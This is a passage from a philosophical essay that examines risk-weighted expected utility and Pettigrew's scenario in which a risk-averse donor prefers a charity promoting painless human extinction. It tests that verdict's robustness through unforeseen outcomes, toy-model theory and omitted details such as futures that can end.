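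Once humanity had the technology to reach the other planet, it would use it to prevent civilisation there, because 0 is better than a gamble worth −2. If it could commit now to never using the technology, waiting would again be worth −2. By humanity's present standards, the new ability does harm because humanity expects to use it in a way it would now prefer to rule out. This is an example of the most common complaint about REU, that people who follow it make plans they will later want to abandon.

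REU can also advise people to refuse free information. Buchak defends this by arguing that information may be misleading. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that this defence doesn't apply to the two-planets scenario, since waiting for a new technology can't mislead anyone.

The result that humanity should go extinct at once holds only if k, the degree of risk aversion, is between about 1.94 and 3.3. Below that range, the gamble on each planet is worth taking and humanity has no reason to go extinct. Above it, waiting is better than extinction now because it halves the chance of a dystopia, from 30% to 15%, and such a cautious chooser cares about little else. The result also depends on the technology's chance of working. At k = 2, waiting is better only if that chance is above about 97%.

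However, humanity in this example has to act before it knows how the other planet would turn out, so it prevents utopias as well as dystopias. If it could find out first and intervene only against a dystopia, waiting would lead to a dystopia with probability 15%, an empty planet with probability 15% and a utopia with probability 70%. At k = 2, waiting would be worth about 21, far more than −2. It would also stochastically dominate extinction now, so it would be better at every k.

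The four-future scenario could support the opposite choice if people had a similar ability, in this case to recognise the long miserable future when it began and end humanity then. At k = 1.5, the donor should support the Happy Future Fund if people would succeed in more than about 59% of cases. But people in that future may be the least able to act. Pettigrew suggests that a small oligarchy might have enslaved them, and an oligarchy that depended on their labour would try to stop them. The usual case for delay can hold under risk aversion only if people would keep the knowledge and power to act in the futures where they most need them.

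### Outcomes nobody has thought of

No list of outcomes can include one that nobody has imagined. Decision theorists call someone who has never considered an outcome unaware of it, and distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, in which the person has considered the outcome and gives it a probability. An adviser in 1850 who listed the ways humanity might end would have left out nuclear war, rather than giving it a low probability, because the idea didn't exist.

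A chooser who suspects that the list of outcomes is incomplete can add one called "something else" and guess its probability and value. Pettigrew calls his middling future a catch-all, but it doesn't serve this purpose because it groups futures that are roughly equally good, while an unforeseen outcome could have any value.

Under expected utility, an unlisted outcome with the same value and probability under every option doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to each total. Under REU, such an outcome can change which option is better. Suppose that something at least as good as the long happy future could come about in a way nobody has thought of, and that neither charity affects its chance. At k = 1.5, a chance of about 1 in 14,000 is enough to make the Happy Future Fund the better choice.

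This happens because the long happy future is no longer the only outcome at the top of the ranking. A gift changes that future's probability by the same amount as before, but REU now gives the change nearly three times the weight. An unlisted horror with the same small probability would have almost no effect, because the risk function is nearly straight at the bottom of the ranking. Nobody can say whether 1 in 14,000 is too high for an outcome they can't describe, so a risk-averse donor has a problem that a risk-neutral donor doesn't.

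In practice, the gift probably does change the chance of surprises, since extinction would rule out nearly all of them, good and bad. Both donors then have to guess whether the surprises in humanity's future would be mostly good. Past surprises may help them a little, but they can't find the answer by listing more known outcomes.

### What other simple models can teach us

Philosophers of science have asked how plainly false models can still be informative. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, in which pennies and dimes on a grid stand for two groups of people. A coin stays where it is if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. The coins soon form sharply separated districts, although no coin needs a majority of its own kind around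 it to stay. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result.

Sugden argues that the grid is an imaginary city that could exist, not a simplified picture of Chicago or any other real city. We reason from it to real cities as we might reason from Baltimore and Philadelphia to Cleveland. The inference is stronger if the result still holds when the model is changed, for example by replacing the squares with hexagons. Such changes help to show which assumptions produce the result. But they only test the result in other models, so the imaginary world must also be credible. Its assumptions should fit together and agree with what we know about causes in the real world. Sugden compares this to a realistic novel, in which the characters can be invented but can't act out of character.

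Hoyningen-Huene, in *Sugden on Economic Models*, accepts that the inference relies on a significant similarity between the two worlds, but calls the inference only a "putative" induction. Whether or not it is an induction, the worlds must be similar in the features that produce the result.

By this standard, Pettigrew's variations test robustness but can't show that his imaginary world is credible. Its least credible feature is a charity that makes human extinction more likely using only peaceful and painless means. Real attempts would probably use violent or reckless methods, whose side effects could reverse the verdict. This is a serious objection to using the scenario to advise a real donor, but a weak one to using it to test a decision rule. A rule that claims to cover all choices must also give acceptable answers in imaginary cases.

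Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, similarly distinguish two uses of very simple models. A model with only the Sun and one planet leaves out the rest of the solar system, but it belongs to a well-confirmed theory, Newtonian mechanics. The theory shows how to add the other planets and improve the prediction, so the model can explain how the planet actually moves. Schelling's grid does not belong to such a theory. Reutlinger and colleagues think that some models like this are best understood as showing how something could happen, which can still be useful for research and teaching.

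Pettigrew's scenario is more like Schelling's grid. It shows how someone could share the longtermist's values and still prefer extinction. REU can incorporate extra futures once we have their probabilities and values, but no well-confirmed theory supplies those numbers. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, describes how models of rational choice become more general as theorists remove their idealisations. Generalising the four-future scenario in this way has produced a condition that covers any number of futures, but the probabilities and values it requires are no easier to supply.

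*The End of Decision Theory* argues for a more radical view, that models of ideal choice shouldn't guide us at all. On this view, decision theory is meant to help explain real behaviour by describing how an idealised decider chooses. The paper argues that we shouldn't imitate such deciders, because much of what they do makes sense only because they differ from us, though it grants that the differences are sometimes small.

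The differences between ideal and real donors are large in the four-future scenario. An ideal donor knows their k exactly and can act on the difference between 1.40 and 1.42. A real donor may be unsure whether to be risk-averse at all. If they average the risk functions for k = 1 and k = 1.5, giving only 1% of the weight to k = 1, they get the second donor's function in the table above and should support the Happy Future Fund.

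Philosophers have no agreed standard for deciding when such differences are small enough. Beck and Jahn note in *Normative Models and Their Success* that there is extensive debate about what makes a descriptive model successful, but hardly any about models meant to guide choices.

### A test for omissions

A detail left out of a scenario matters if including it would move a quantity past its break-even value, the point at which the verdict changes.

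Pettigrew assumes that the Quiet End Foundation's extinction would be painless, but even a year of the worst possible pain for everyone would not change the verdict. If all ten billion people suffered this before they died, the value of extinction would fall by 10^10 units, and the gap between extinction and the middling future would widen by a tenth. At k = 1.5, the left-hand side of the four-future condition would rise from 4.15 × 10^11 to about 4.25 × 10^11, still far below the 10^12 on the right. The pain would have to last about 59 years to change the verdict.

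The assumption that the two extreme futures never change looks more innocent. In the long miserable future, nearly everyone suffers for a billion years without a revolution, a collapse or a reform that succeeds. The long happy future is just as stable. Suppose that in each century there is a small chance that the extreme happiness or misery ends, and that people then live mediocre lives for the rest of the billion years. If this chance is the same for both futures, the condition at k = 1.5 changes as follows:

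| Chance per century that the happiness or misery ends | Left-hand side | Right-hand side | Better charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 × 10^11 | 10 × 10^11 | Quiet End Foundation |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.6 × 10^11 | 6.3 × 10^11 | Quiet End Foundation |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.2 × 10^11 | 1.0 × 10^11 | Happy Future Fund |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^11 | 0.1 × 10^11 | Happy Future Fund |

The verdict changes when the chance that an extreme future ends reaches about 1 in 1.25 million per century. Shortening the extreme futures makes them matter less but doesn't affect the middling one, so the middling future eventually determines the choice. Even at a chance of 1 in a million per century, the misery would last 100 million years on average, far longer than any human institution has survived.

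A defender of the scenario could say that Pettigrew's probabilities refer only to happiness or misery that lasts the full billion years. But if either state has a 1 in a million chance of ending each century, it is about 22,000 times as likely to begin as to last that long. The long happy future would then begin with a probability of about 22%, and the Happy Future Fund would win by a much wider margin.

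A better defence is that the table includes only half of what was missing. If happiness and misery can end, ordinary futures might also turn happy or miserable later. Suppose this doubles the chance of each extreme, while the 1 in a million chance of ending stays the same. The right-hand side rises to roughly 2 × 10^11 and the left-hand side to only about 1.6 × 10^11, so the Quiet End Foundation is better again.

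Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues that idealised models distort their subjects as a whole, so we cannot justify each idealisation by showing that it is a harmless distortion, separable from the rest of the model. A test that restores what a scenario omits should therefore restore related omissions together, such as all the ways in which one kind of future can turn into another. Rice would justify idealised models by appeal to universality, the fact that systems with very different details can behave alike. For choices about catastrophe, the nearest equivalent is a verdict that stays the same across scenarios with quite different omissions. The choice between Pettigrew's two charities has no such stable verdict at k = 1.5, because the preferred charity changes when the extreme futures can end and changes back when ordinary futures can turn into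 them.
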